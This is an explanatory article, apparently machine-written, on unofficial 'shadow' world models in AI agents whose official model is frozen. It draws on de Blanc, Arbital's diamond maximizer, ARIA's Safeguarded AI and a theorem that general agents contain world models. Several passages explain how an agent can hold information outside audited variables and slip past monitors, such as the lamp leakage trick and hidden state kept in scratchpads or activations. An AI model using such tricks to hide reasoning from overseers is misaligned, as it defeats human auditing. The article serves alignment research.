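# Unofficial world models in AI agents whose official world model is frozen

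## What it means to freeze an agent's world model

An artificial agent is a program that takes in information about its surroundings and chooses actions that serve some goal. Many agents choose with the help of a world model, which is whatever in the agent predicts how the world will change, including in response to the agent's own actions. The part of a chess program that works out the position after each candidate move is a world model, and so is the part of a satnav that estimates the arrival time for each route. Some AI alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend, have considered freezing the world model so that goals written in its terms keep their meaning while the rest of the agent learns. A capable agent might then build a second, unofficial model elsewhere, with uncertain effects on those goals. No experiment has tested a complete system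 of this kind, so the evidence comes from thought experiments, a theorem, and experiments on separate parts of it.

### Models, policies and goals

Researchers use "world model" loosely, for video generators, learned simulators and many other things. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) defines the term more precisely, using a standard formalism. At each step the world is in some state. The agent receives an observation, which may reveal only part of that state, and takes an action. The state then changes with probabilities that depend on the old state and the action. The agent's policy takes the task and the history (every observation and action so far) and gives a probability to each possible next action. A reward function scores how well the task is going.

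Zhu points out that a policy can contain a model of the world without having any component that a designer would label as one. History also stays useful in an unfamiliar environment even when the agent can observe the full physical state, because past changes in that state are evidence about the rules that govern it.

An ontology is the list of things, properties and relations that a world model can represent. A satnav's ontology has roads, junctions and speeds. If it has no entry for pedestrians, the satnav can't represent one, however far it is driven, until somebody adds the entry.

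Designers want to freeze an agent's world model because a goal written by hand has to be written in some ontology. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, treated a goal as a utility function, a rule that gives a number to every state the ontology allows. If the agent later adopts a better ontology with different states, the rule no longer applies to anything, which de Blanc called an ontological crisis. For example, an agent might have the goal of keeping a room at a certain temperature, defined by the movement of atoms, and then adopt a physics in which atoms are not basic objects.

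Freezing the ontology prevents this, but de Blanc wrote that "an agent with a fixed ontology is not a very powerful agent," and therefore looked for ways to translate the goal instead. Designers could also define the goal over the agent's own inputs, since the set of possible inputs never changes. De Blanc found this unsatisfactory because inputs are only a proxy for what the designers care about, and the agent may manipulate whatever produces them.

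The official model is the world model that the designers chose and froze. The official variables are the quantities in that model, and the designers write the agent's goals in terms of these variables.

### Proposals to hold the model still

The simplest proposal came from a participant in a 2016 discussion on an online forum about AI risk, who wondered whether designers could permanently anchor an agent to its first ontology, but only for judging outcomes. The agent could build any models it needed, but it would have to assign value using only the original concepts. A looser variant would let the agent rewrite its values in a better ontology, but only after it found a translation under which the old and new ontologies agreed on questions of value.

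The appeal is that an agent anchored in this way should go on valuing people after it learns to describe them as cellular machinery, just as a doctor who learns cell biology does not stop caring about patients. But the suggestion was only a few sentences long and did not explain the hard part, which is how an agent that plans with one set of concepts works out the values of variables in another.

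Thane Ruthenis's *Research Agenda* (2025) proposes building an "inert" standalone world model, with no agent or policy on top of it. The model would be powerful enough to yield, for instance, methods for understanding neural networks or for raising adult intelligence, and people would study it roughly as they study a large codebase. To get one, Ruthenis would compress a huge and varied body of data into its shortest description, with length measured in a language people can already read, such as Python. If Python suited the universe badly, the compression process would first define a better language, and Ruthenis expects the shortest definition to be a chain of simple steps that a patient reader could follow. The plan assumes that the world has a layered structure of the sort human concepts already track. If it doesn't, the shortest description could be unreadable.

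Ruthenis does not propose freezing an agent's model, although a finished standalone model would be an obvious candidate for someone else to freeze. One subproblem in the agenda is directly relevant to freezing, which is that the same concept attaches to different raw data at different times. For example, the front page of an online newsletter is about different events each day, and a cone cell in the eye responds to whatever the eye is pointed at. Ruthenis argues that no fixed function from raw data to concepts stays valid, so a system has to search for the right match as it runs. Even if designers permanently fixed the list of official variables, they would still need a flexible, learned part to work out the values of those variables from sensor data.

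Lin, Xu and Li (2025), in *Position Paper*, take a related worry much further. They argue that symbolic rules cannot constrain a learning system, because the system can change what the symbols mean and so comply "in form, but not in intent". In one of their examples, a pupil learns in class about a Soviet army dog whose body went back to its motherland, and asks why it went to China. The pupil's textbooks had always used "motherland" to refer to China, so the wrong definition had worked until that lesson. The argument is theoretical and concerns symbolic rules in general rather than frozen world models. They also favour a different remedy, which is to give AI systems "neural organs" for perceiving costs, because they think costs keep words tied to their meanings in people. That remedy would leave open who fixes the ontology, and how.

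The most developed plan for a human-approved model comes from the Safeguarded AI programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). The programme set out to let AI systems act in critical settings only behind a "gatekeeper" that checks proofs about their behaviour. Dalrymple (2024) argued in *Safeguarded AI* that a claim about physical safety needs a mathematical model of the surroundings in which the AI will act, because harm happens there and not in the AI's outputs. A specification might limit the probability that the AI injures someone who would have been unharmed if it had done nothing. Every proof assumes that the model is correct, so teams of humans must audit it.

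Dalrymple's programme, however, sought a meta-ontology rather than one fixed ontology. A meta-ontology is a framework in which people and AI assistants can state many different ontologies, such as the framework of differential equations. The programme also planned a version-control system for updates and patches to the models, so a model stays fixed only between one approved version and the next. The network that acts is separate from the model. One process trains the network, and another tries to prove that it meets the specification in the modelled environment.

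In late 2025 the programme abandoned the machine-learning arm that was to develop such systems. ARIA (2025) explained in an interview that the programme now expected many of the necessary capabilities to arrive soon by default. Ammann set out the revised plan in *Safeguarded AI* in May 2026. The plan moves the £18 million meant for machine learning into mathematical tools and ends the programme in late 2027. Ammann also judges timely international agreement on a gatekeeper less likely than before. The programme's page, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, gives total backing of £59 million and puts cybersecurity first among the applications. Ammann's plan still includes the audited model, along with the meta-ontology, human review of specifications and assumptions, and run-time checks on whether incoming observations fit the model.

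### A robot, a corridor and a door

In an invented example of the difficulty, a delivery robot makes the same trip repeatedly. The short route goes through a corridor with a door and takes 2 minutes if the door is open and 10 if it is shut. A detour always takes 5 minutes. The robot must choose a route before it can see the door, but its camera records the door at some point on every trip, whichever route it takes. The goal is to keep its average travel time low.

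In the frozen model, the door has a ½ chance of being open on each trip, regardless of earlier trips. The corridor therefore takes ½ × 2 + ½ × 10 = 6 minutes on average, longer than the 5-minute detour, so a robot that plans with the frozen model always takes the detour.

In reality, the door alternates between open and shut from one trip to the next. A robot that stores one bit recording whether the door was open on the last trip can take the corridor if it was shut and the detour if it was open. Half its trips take 2 minutes and half take 5, for an average of 3.5 minutes.

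| Robot's rule | Average minutes if the door were random, as in the frozen model | Average minutes with the real door |
|---|---|---|
| Always take the detour | 5 | 5 |
| Always take the corridor | 6 | 6 |
| Corridor after a shut door, detour after an open one | 5.5 | 3.5 |
| The same rule with the stored bit reversed | 5.5 | 7.5 |

In the third row, the frozen model predicts that the robot with a memory will take half a minute longer per trip than the robot that always detours, but on real trips it is a minute and a half faster. Training the policy entirely inside a simulation built from the frozen model therefore gives it no reason to use the memory bit, while training it on real trips rewards it for doing so. The gap between the official model and the world creates pressure towards an unofficial model, but that pressure affects the policy only if real results shape its behaviour.

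The frozen model is also right about how often the door is open. An auditor who checked the door on every trip for a month would find it open half the time and approve the model. The model is wrong about the order of open and closed doors. A check on order would catch this quickly, because the frozen model gives twenty strictly alternating trips a probability of about 1 in 520,000. Run-time checks like those in Ammann's plan would have to test sequences as well as totals.

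### Three ways to arrange the freeze

Whether the robot can exploit the alternation depends on which parts of it the designers have closed off.

In the strictest arrangement, the policy receives only the current values of the official variables and carries nothing over from one moment to the next. Those values are the same before each trip, so the policy cannot tell an odd trip from an even one, and 5 minutes is the best it can do. Even then, a named variable may carry information beyond what its name says, which is called leakage. Suppose the official variables include whether the robot's lamp is on. A policy that switches the lamp on when passing an open door, and off when passing a shut one, can read the missing bit from the lamp variable at the start of the next trip. It then gets down to 3.5 minutes using only official inputs.

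A more permissive design keeps the official model and writes the goal in its variables, but also gives the policy raw sensor input, memory, or both. Memory is enough for the robot, as the table shows. Raw input could be enough without memory if a caretaker's trolley stood near the starting point whenever the door was about to be open, and the official ontology had no entry for trolleys. Language-model agents fit this design almost by definition, since they read raw text and keep much of it in context while they work. The AI systems in Dalrymple's scheme probably fit it too, because the audited model limits what people can prove about the acting network, not what the network computes. A valid proof would still cover a network that makes its own predictions, as long as the real surroundings stayed within the model's assumptions, but the alternating door breaks the assumptions of the robot's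 official model.

The forum suggestion freezes only the valuation. The robot may learn openly that the door alternates, and the frozen part only counts minutes. The robot's predictions don't suffer, but its new world model has to be translated into terms the old valuation can score. In De Blanc's scheme, a function maps each state of the new ontology to a probability distribution over states of the old one, and the agent scores the result with the old utility function. This mapping is trivial for minutes. For a variable such as "the patient is well", it has to settle cases that nobody foresaw when writing the old ontology, and an error in the mapping changes what the agent pursues even though the utility function stays the same.

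### What counts as a shadow model

A shadow model is information held outside the official model's variables that changes what the agent does. It must predict something that those variables do not.

Information theory can express the first two. Conditional mutual information, written I(X; Y | Z), measures in bits how much knowledge of X reduces uncertainty about Y for somebody who already knows Z. It is zero when X adds nothing. Let V be the current values of the official variables, M the contents of some store in the agent or its surroundings, H the history so far, and Y a future event. Then the conditions are

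I(M; H | V) > 0

I(M; Y | V) > 0

The first inequality holds when the store keeps something about the past that the official variables have dropped. A tally of the ceiling lights the robot has passed would satisfy it but be useless. The second inequality requires that the stored information help predict what comes next. It implies the first if everything the store holds about the future comes from the past. In the door example, both quantities equal one bit, because the next door is a 50/50 guess without the stored bit and certain with it.

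Y has to be something that the agent's actions cannot bring about, or the tester has to choose those actions at random. Otherwise the tester would mistake a stored plan for a prediction. A robot with "take the detour" in its memory holds information about where it will be in three minutes, but the tester can't tell from this whether it has modelled the door.

The condition about actions is causal, so correlation can't show whether it holds. Testing it requires changing M while holding V fixed and checking whether the probabilities of the actions change. For example, reversing the robot's bit makes the robot enter the corridor exactly when the door is shut, which raises its average time to 7.5 minutes. If a robot logged every door but never used the log, changing the log would not affect its behavior, so the log would not be a shadow model.

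Stored information can help predict the world without changing what a robot does, even if the robot makes the best use of everything it stores. Suppose the door changes state between trips with probability q, so that q = 1 is strict alternation. After a shut door, the corridor takes 2q + 10(1 − q) = 10 − 8q minutes on average, which beats the detour only when q is above 5/8. At q = 0.6, the stored bit still predicts the next door slightly better than chance (about 0.03 bits), but the detour is the best choice whatever the bit's value. The official model can therefore be somewhat wrong without a shadow model improving the robot's choices.

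These formulas do not detect the lamp trick. The lamp is an official variable, so V already contains the bit and the second quantity is zero. To detect the trick, one has to compare what the lamp actually predicts about the door with what it should predict under the official model, which is nothing.

Training sets the weights of a neural network, and these can hold the general rule that doors alternate. The state of this particular door has to be stored in something that changes between trips, and a shadow model could store it in four places. The first is the network's latent activations, the numbers it computes internally while it runs. The second is the context, the input a language model is currently processing. If earlier door reports are still there, the model may learn the pattern from them without any change to its weights, which is called in-context learning. The third is a scratchpad,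 the text an agent produces for itself while working on a task, where it might write "shut last time, so try the corridor". The fourth is external memory, meaning files, notes, code or marks in the environment that the agent writes and later reads, such as a chalk line on the floor. People can read the scratchpad and external memory if they know where to look and the agent writes plainly. They can read the context too, but the pattern the model draws from it may not be written there. To get the door's state out of the activations, a researcher has to train a probe, a small separate model that learns to read one chosen quantity from a network's internal activity.

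## The diamond maker that believes only in classical atoms

An agent can also hold an unofficial model inside the official one, written in the official vocabulary. The standard example is a thought experiment in *Ontology identification problem*, a page on Arbital, a website that explained open problems in AI alignment. The agent has almost unlimited computing power and aims to make as much diamond as possible. Its designers have frozen its ontology at the physics of about 1900, in which atoms have no parts.

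The goal comes from a companion page, *Diamond maximizer* (Yudkowsky, 2015). Yudkowsky picked diamond because it has a crisp physical definition, unlike most things people value. If nobody can specify a diamond-making agent even with unlimited computing power, the complexity of human values can't be the whole difficulty. The agent's score is the total time that carbon atoms spend covalently bonded (sharing electrons) to exactly four other carbon atoms. An earlier version specified three, which would have led the agent to make something more like graphite. Yudkowsky corrected it after a reader, Malcolm Ocean, asked whether the number should be four.

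### From every program to every atomic universe

Arbital starts from AIXI, a theoretical agent devised by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. AIXI considers every computer program that could be turning its actions into its sensory inputs and rewards. It initially gives shorter programs more weight, then shifts weight towards those that predict well, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. A bounded variant, AIXI-tl, considers only programs shorter than l bits that finish within time t.

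Designers can't simply replace AIXI's reward with a count of diamonds, because they don't know what anything inside a program means. They only know that its outputs are predictions of the data from AIXI's webcam. One program might contain a model of every atom on Earth in an unknown format. Another might simulate a universe in which a superintelligent civilisation evolves and has some reason to predict the webcam data. According to Arbital, the designers would have to decode that universe, find the civilisation and read its thoughts to find the diamonds. Rewarding the agent for seeing pictures of diamonds wouldn't help, since it could show itself pictures.

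AIXI-atomic avoids this by considering only simulated universes of classical atoms. Each atom has a number for its element (6 for carbon) and a list of the atoms it is bonded to. The goal is to maximise the number of carbon atoms whose lists contain exactly four other carbon atoms. Every hypothesis has the same format, so the agent can count these atoms in any future it considers.

Arbital makes two generous assumptions to make the example workable. The first is that the frozen laws include whatever patches they need to match everything the programmers have observed, since classical physics fails even for some everyday phenomena (it implies that a hot object gives off unlimited energy at short wavelengths). The second is that every simulated universe contains one indestructible computer that houses the agent, and a fixed rule converts the simulated light that reaches the webcam into webcam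 data.

The rest works as in AIXI. The agent gives each atomic universe a starting probability and updates the probabilities as webcam data arrives. For each possible action, it works out how much diamond would exist in each universe over some finite period and averages the results, weighted by probability. It then takes the action with the highest average.

### A computer made of atoms

The real universe is quantum-mechanical, so the agent will eventually see experimental results that a universe of classical atoms would not ordinarily produce. It cannot conclude that carbon atoms are really nuclei with six protons, as its designers might hope, because none of the hypotheses available to it contains a proton.

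Some of its hypotheses, however, contain computers. A computer made of classical atoms can run a simulation of quantum physics, and the simulation can control what the webcam receives. A hypothesis with such a computer obeys the designers' restriction because it contains only classical atoms. According to Arbital, it should become the simplest permitted explanation of the evidence.

The change follows from ordinary Bayesian updating. Suppose a direct theory, in which the laboratory is just an arrangement of atoms, competes with a theory in which a computer simulates the laboratory. The simulator takes an extra 1,000,000 bits to describe, and each extra bit halves a theory's starting probability. The direct theory predicts slightly worse and loses an average of 0.01 bit per observation relative to the simulator. That is about what a theory loses if it gives a detector a 50% chance of clicking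 when the detector really clicks 56% of the time. After n observations, the simulator's lead in bits is

0.01n − 1,000,000

which reaches zero at n = 100 million.

| Observations | Simulator's lead in bits | Odds |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000,000 | −900,000 | 2^900,000 to 1 for the direct theory |
| 99,999,000 | −10 | About 1,000 to 1 for the direct theory |
| 100,000,000 | 0 | Even |
| 100,001,000 | 10 | About 1,000 to 1 for the simulator |
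| 200,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 2^1,000,000 to 1 for the simulator |

These figures are invented, but they show how sudden the change could be. If each frame from a webcam running at 30 frames a second is one observation, the direct theory stays more probable for about 39 days. Its odds then go from a thousand to one in favour to a thousand to one against in just over a minute, on average. Random variation in the data might move the crossover by an hour or two.

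A simulator with a longer description only delays the crossover. With a billion extra bits, it comes after 100 billion observations. Adding a list of exceptions to the direct theory doesn't prevent it, because each exception lengthens the theory without helping to predict the next observation, while the simulator's extra length counts only once. The simulator's physical size doesn't matter, since the prior penalizes description length and a vast machine with a repetitive structure can have a short description.

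### What happens to the goal

Once the simulator hypothesis becomes the most probable, the agent treats the Earth as data in a computer's memory. A diamond in a jeweller's window then corresponds to the states of some memory cells rather than to type-6 atoms with four type-6 neighbours, so the agent doesn't count it as diamond. The agent now tries to increase the amount of diamond in the universe it supposes exists outside the simulation.

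The official variables now encode a second model, although nobody has edited the goal and the agent has not changed its ontology. There has been no ontological crisis in de Blanc's sense, because the old utility function still assigns a number to every state the agent considers. This is the delivery robot's lamp trick on a much larger scale, and the formulas for detecting information outside the official variables fail here for the same reason. An auditor who checked that every hypothesis contained only atoms, obeying only the approved laws, would find nothing wrong.

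Arbital also describes the failure in terms of what the agent cares about. Imagine a second agent that does believe in universes without basic atoms, but gives all of them the same utility, c. If p is the total probability of those universes, the second agent values an action a at

p × c + (1 − p) × (expected diamond after a, if atoms are basic)

The first term is the same for every action, so only the second can affect the choice. As long as p is below 1, this agent ranks its actions exactly as AIXI-atomic does. Restricting what an agent can believe therefore has the same effect on its behaviour as making it indifferent to the possibilities the restriction rules out. Designers who freeze an ontology are thus making a choice about values, even if they think it concerns only physics.

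Arbital does not predict what AIXI-atomic would do. If the agent thought that its actions had no effect outside the simulation, the simulator theory would favour no action over any other. The agent's choice would then depend on less probable theories, including the direct theory, and it might go on making ordinary diamonds. But this would require every theory more probable than the direct theory to be neutral too. In some of them, the computer presumably has operators who respond to what the agent does, and even a tiny expected effect on the diamonds outside could outweigh a direct theory with odds of 2^1,000,000 to 1 against it. The agent would then act on its guesses about these operators, who don't exist.

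### How expressive the frozen model has to be

The result holds only if the official vocabulary can express arbitrary computation. Even a simple vocabulary can do this. Conway's Game of Life has only a grid of cells that are on or off and a short rule for updating them, and people have built working computers in it. A vocabulary of solid objects that can move, collide and stay where they are put may well be enough. The agent must also be free to suppose that the objects are arranged as a computer, which it couldn't do if the designers had frozen the arrangement as well as the laws.

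The agent also needs ample computing power to use the simulator theory, because it has to simulate the atoms of a computer that is itself simulating quantum physics. The known general methods for simulating quantum systems on a classical computer take time that grows exponentially with the number of interacting particles. An AIXI-tl version of the agent would consider the simulator only if it fit within the limits l and t. No physical machine could run AIXI-atomic as described, so we can't use the thought experiment to estimate how likely a real system is to adopt such a theory. A real system might still find a version that needs less computation, using a few official variables to represent a missing one.

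A less expressive frozen model would fail differently. Updating would lead the agent to the permitted theory that lost the fewest bits per observation relative to the truth, and the agent would keep losing those bits. The delivery robot's official model is an extreme case, because its predictions score one bit per trip worse than the truth and it contains no better theory.

If AIXI-atomic could not represent the simulator, it would probably treat quantum effects as noise. Its count would still refer, more or less, to real carbon atoms, and it could make real diamonds by chemistry. But it could never plan to turn other elements into carbon, because atoms in its model have no parts. Carbon makes up well under 1% of the ordinary matter in the universe, so the agent could make only a small fraction of the diamond that is possible in principle.

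Designers therefore face a trade-off in how expressive to make the official model. An expressive model can learn the missing physics, but this can change what the goal refers to. A restricted model keeps the goal closer to its intended meaning but predicts badly. If the policy is trained on real results, it is then rewarded for keeping better predictions outside the official model.

Arbital notes that a realistic agent would use a map with several levels, thinking about wings when it designs aircraft and atoms when it does chemistry. Such an agent would probably run into the problem long before it discovered what lies beneath quarks, because it would find a more efficient way to represent diamonds first. Arbital reported no known formal account of how to assign probabilities to such maps, even for an agent with unlimited computing power.

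### Translating the goal instead of freezing it

The alternative is to let the ontology change and translate the goal into the new one, which Arbital calls utility rebinding. For the diamond maker, this would mean replacing "type-6 atom" with "nucleus containing six protons". According to Arbital, nobody had even a candidate formula for doing this. That seems slightly unfair to de Blanc, who had proposed and tested one in 2011, though only for very small models.

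De Blanc's method applies to finite-state models, in which the world is in one of a fixed number of hidden states. For each of the agent's actions, a table T gives the probabilities of the next state given the current one. Another table, A, gives the probabilities of what the agent senses in each state. These tables describe the model completely. The old model has tables T₀ and A₀, and the new one has T₁ and A₁.

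The method looks for the map φ from new states to old ones and a map ψ from old states to new ones. If the pair is good, translating a new state into the old model with φ, applying an action there, and translating the result back with ψ should give nearly the same result as applying the action in the new model. That is, ψT₀φ, read from right to left, should be close to T₁ for every action. Likewise, φT₁ψ should be close to T₀. The two models should also predict similar sensor readings for corresponding states, so A₀φ should be close to A₁, and A₁ψ close to A₀.

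De Blanc measured closeness with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is the average number of bits lost by predicting with one distribution when another is true. The direct atomic theory failed because of this same kind of loss. A search program starts with random maps and keeps making small changes that reduce the total divergence. The value of a new state is then the average value of the old states that φ assigns to it.

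De Blanc tested the method on a corridor. The agent first believes that the corridor has four squares, and its goal is to stand on the rightmost one. It can move left or right and can sense only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere between. It then learns that the corridor has five squares. In the best of 10 runs, the method matched the ends to the ends, the new second square to the old second, and the new fourth to the old third. It matched the new middle square almost equally to the old second and third. The rightmost square kept its value of 1 and the others got 0, as most people would expect.

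This goal was easy to translate because the agent's sensors pick out the right end in both models. If the goal had been to stand on the second square from the left, the same map would give the new second square a value of 1 and the new middle square about 0.5, so an agent in the middle would get about half credit. The original goal doesn't specify whether it should. The search program found the map by matching the structure of the two models, without any information about why somebody wanted the agent on that square.

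Arbital raises the same difficulty with carbon-14, which forms the same bonds as ordinary carbon but has two extra neutrons. A programmer who had never heard of neutrons could not have said whether it counts. Yudkowsky's definition allows any number of neutrons, but he already knew about them. Borderline cases could matter a great deal for a category such as "person". Arbital's example is the chimpanzee, which has many but not all of the parts of a human mind.

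De Blanc described the method as ad hoc, limited to one class of models and too slow for large ones. It assumes that the agent's sensors and possible actions stay the same, and it leaves open how to handle continuous states or two models with time steps of different lengths. The search also got stuck at several different solutions, even with only four and five squares. In the method's favour, the programmers need to understand only the first ontology, and they could use the method to work out the translations to a whole family of ontologies before turning the agent on.

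The corridor example may not tell us much about the move from atoms to quantum fields. *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents* (Pärnpuu, 2016) argues that the phrase "ontology identification problem" covers many problems, which vary in difficulty and need different methods. In many of them, the new model describes the world at a different level of detail. Adding a square to the corridor is a mild change of this kind. If nothing in the new ontology behaves quite like the old objects, there may be no good map between the two.

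### Transparent priors

Arbital suggests freezing less than the whole ontology but more than AIXI does. A "transparent prior" allows only hypotheses written in a language whose structure people understand. The language can still be general enough to explain any computable series of observations, but not every computer program counts as an explanation. Arbital gives the unrealistic example of a dynamic Bayesian network, a diagram of variables with arrows from causes to effects across successive moments. A designer could look in such a network for the cause of a picture of a diamond, but wouldn't know where to find it in an arbitrary program.

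The designers might hope that the best explanation of the world in a rich enough language would already include diamond as a natural category. They could then write a program that searches the model for the right structure, such as a small unit bonded to four similar units in a tetrahedron, without knowing the category's label in advance. They could rerun the program whenever the model changed. They could also search for whatever causes pictures of diamonds, or have the agent ask them about doubtful cases.

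The earlier calculation shows when this would work. The simulator won because the direct theory lost 0.01 bit per observation. If the language can state quantum physics directly, the direct theory loses nothing, and the simulator never makes up for its extra bits. Arbital concedes, however, that a Bayesian network might have no natural way to represent the world except by simulating some other program, in which case the diamond maker's problem returns. So the designers have to bet that their language suits undiscovered physics, though that is a safer bet than naming the basic objects. Dalrymple's meta-ontology involves a similar bet.

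The search methods also have weaknesses. Arbital credits the alignment researcher Paul Christiano with observing that a distant superintelligence could simulate many copies of an agent's situation. If the agent couldn't tell whether it was in one of the simulations, the most probable cause of its pictures of diamonds might be whatever that superintelligence chose. Asking the programmers requires finding them, and an agent that had learned that programmers are made of carbon atoms might find none in a universe of quantum fields.

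### Whether the toy example creates the difficulty

A comment under the Arbital page, probably by Christiano, argues that the diamond problem is misleading because such a simple goal tempts people to write down a model of the world and point to the diamond in it. According to the comment, everybody agrees that this approach won't work for real goals, and it is nearly as obvious that it won't work for diamonds. The proposals that the commenter took seriously define what an agent should do in terms of its perceptions, or have it learn what words refer to. The process that first taught the agent what a programmer is could teach it again after the agent adopts a new physics, or the meaning might adjust along with the agent's other beliefs.

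The commenter returned six months later, still thought the objection serious, and added that the philosopher Nick Bostrom had apparently reached it independently. When pressed, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky worked, had fallen back on a subtler justification, but the commenter knew of no published version of it. The commenter does grant that there is some real problem in getting agents to care about things in the outside world. In a milder, signed comment on the companion page, Christiano doubts that making diamonds is much easier than the problem people really care about.

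The objection is a good reason not to treat AIXI-atomic as a forecast for AI systems in general, since most have no hand-written ontology. It is a much weaker defense of a proposal to freeze a world model, because choosing a model and writing the goal in its variables is the strategy that the comment calls a dead end. Learning what words refer to might avoid the diamond maker's mistake, but only by moving the meaning of the goal into a part of the agent that nobody has frozen. Designers would then need to find out what that part represents. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) later posed this problem for trained neural networks.

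## The theorem that general agents contain a world model

AIXI-atomic has a world model because its designers gave it one. Most trained agents have no part with that label, and researchers have long disagreed about whether they need one. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that a sufficiently general agent does, whereas the roboticist Rodney Brooks had argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model, and that an agent could behave intelligently just by reacting to what it senses. According to the theorem, anyone who can see how a sufficiently general agent chooses between goals can work out, to within a known error, how its surroundings behave. If the agent's official model is wrong about those surroundings, the agent must hold better information somewhere else.

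### What the theorem assumes

In the theorem, the agent's environment is a controlled Markov process with a finite number of states and at least two actions. Each action in each state leads to each possible next state with a fixed probability, regardless of what happened earlier. The agent always sees the full current state and can get from any state to any other, though perhaps only after several attempts. A world model here is a table of estimates of these probabilities, with a bound on their error.

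The simplest goals are to reach a certain state or take a certain action, either now, at the next step or eventually. A goal may require the agent to achieve several of these in order, and the number of sub-goals in the sequence is its depth, n. A goal can also include alternatives. Richens and colleagues give the example of a maintenance robot that must either repair a machine in a series of steps or find an engineer and report the fault. To do well, the robot must be able to judge which option is more likely to work.

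The agent is a policy that takes in a goal and the history so far. For every goal up to depth n, its chance of success must be at least (1 − δ) times that of the best possible policy, where δ is the agent's failure rate. With δ = 0.5, for example, the agent must succeed at least 40% of the time on a goal that the best policy achieves 80% of the time. The theorem assumes that the agent always makes the same choice in the same situation, but nothing else about its training or internals.

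Let p be the true probability of one particular transition, and p̂ the estimate that a tester can calculate from the agent's choices. Then

|p̂ − p| ≤ √( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

Suppose the delivery robot meets a stiff door that opens on 90% of pushes, and the robot can handle goals of depth 51. If it never does worse than the best policy, the probability estimated from its choices is off by at most √(0.18/50) = 0.06. If δ = 0.5, the error is at most √(0.18/25) ≈ 0.085. If the frozen model puts the probability at 0.5, it is wrong by 0.4, so the robot's choices carry information that the official model lacks.

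The bound is much weaker for rare events. For a transition with a probability of 1 in 1,000, the same perfect robot could be off by about 0.006, six times the probability. It could treat a rare accident as impossible and still meet the standard. So we can't assume that a capable agent's unofficial model covers the unlikely events that designers may worry about most.

### How the first action gives away a probability

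To estimate the probability that a push opens the door, the tester gives the robot a goal with two branches. In the first branch, the robot takes action a, then pushes the door 25 times, and the door opens at most k times. In the second, it takes action b, then pushes the door 25 times, and the door opens more than k times. The initial action, the 25 pushes and the 25 outcomes make 51 sub-goals.

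The robot has unlimited time to return to the door between pushes, and it always gets there eventually. Its chance of success therefore depends only on how often the door opens and which branch it picks. Its first action shows which branch it has picked, so the tester can stop watching after that.

The tester asks again with different values of k. "More than k" is the better choice when k is small, and "at most k" is better when k is large. The tester can work out the probability from the value of k at which the robot switches.

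| k | Chance of at most k openings | Chance of more than k openings | Better branch | Better branch if the door opened on 50% of pushes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 0.0000015 | Almost 1 | More than k | At most k |
| 18 | 0.01 | 0.99 | More than k | At most k |
| 21 | 0.24 | 0.76 | More than k | At most k |
| 22 | 0.46 | 0.54 | More than k | At most k |
| 23 | 0.73 | 0.27 | At most k | At most k |

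A perfect robot first chooses "at most k" when k is 23. Richens and colleagues subtract 0.5 from that and divide by the number of pushes, which gives 22.5/25 = 0.9. A robot with δ = 0.5 might switch at 22 instead, because the two branches are almost equally good there, and the estimate would then be 0.86. It couldn't switch at 21, because there the worse branch is less than a third as likely to succeed as the better one.

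A robot that relied on the frozen 0.5 would switch at 12 or 13. With k at 13, it would choose a branch with about a 1 in 670,000 chance of success when the other was almost certain to succeed, so its failure rate would be close to 1. The robot therefore can't both follow the official number and be good at these goals.

The proof only needs the agent to be good at some of the goals of depth n. For each transition, it uses one family of these two-branch goals, each with a different k.

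### The experiment

Richens and colleagues tried the method in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on random walks of 500 to 10,000 steps, ten agents for each length. They then estimated the transition probabilities from the agents' choices, using a simpler set of goals.

Every agent failed some goals completely at every depth tested, so δ was 1 and the theorem guaranteed nothing. The method still worked, with the average error falling roughly as 1/√n, where n was the greatest depth at which an agent's average failure rate was at most 0.04.

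| Steps of training | Average error, test goals up to depth 10 | Up to depth 50 | Up to depth 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.171 | 0.157 | 0.155 |
| 4,000 | 0.088 | 0.054 | 0.049 |
| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.034 | 0.031 |

Deeper test goals soon stop reducing the error, but more training continues to reduce it. This suggests that most of the remaining error comes from the agent's own mistakes. The method recovers what the agent has learned, including those mistakes, which is what someone looking for a shadow model would want.

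However, the agents in this experiment were model-based. Each built a table of probabilities from its random walk and used it to plan. The tester used only the agents' choices, so the experiment shows that choices can reveal a model that is known to exist. It did not test a neural network with no built-in model, or an agent with both an official model and an unofficial one.

### Agents with only immediate goals

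The theorem does not apply to an agent whose goals concern only the next state. To choose perfectly, such an agent only needs to know which action is most likely to reach each set of target states, and a list of those actions does not limit what any single probability could be. Richens and colleagues proved this by imagining a world in which all actions have the same effects. Every choice is optimal in that world, whether a given probability is 0.01 or 0.99, so no method could recover the probability from the agent's choices.

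The exemption is narrower than it sounds, because the choices can still reveal how a probability compares with a threshold. Suppose the delivery robot on its usual route takes the corridor after finding the door shut. It is then acting as though the door changes state between trips with probability at least 5/8. The choice doesn't show whether the robot's figure is 0.7 or 1, but the stored bit behind the choice is still a shadow model.

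*Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (Harwood, Faustino and Altair, 2026) calculates how much information a policy must contain about its environment if it is perfect at one task. Someone who knows nothing about an environment with N states and m actions gains exactly N log₂ m bits of information about it by learning which memoryless policy earns the most reward there. This holds for any reward that differs between at least two states. It holds even for reward collected over a single step, provided the agent might start in any state.

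With 20 states and 5 actions, the policy contains about 46 bits of information. That is far short of a full model, because the environment has 20 × 5 × 19 = 1,900 independent probabilities. The 46-bit figure assumes that the observer starts with no knowledge of the environment. Somebody who already had the official model might learn less, and would learn nothing if that model led to the best action in every state. An agent with one fixed goal therefore needs a shadow model much less than an agent that accepts many goals.

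### Random choices, hidden states and simpler goals

ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme funded both this work and *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026), which removes two of the original theorem's assumptions.

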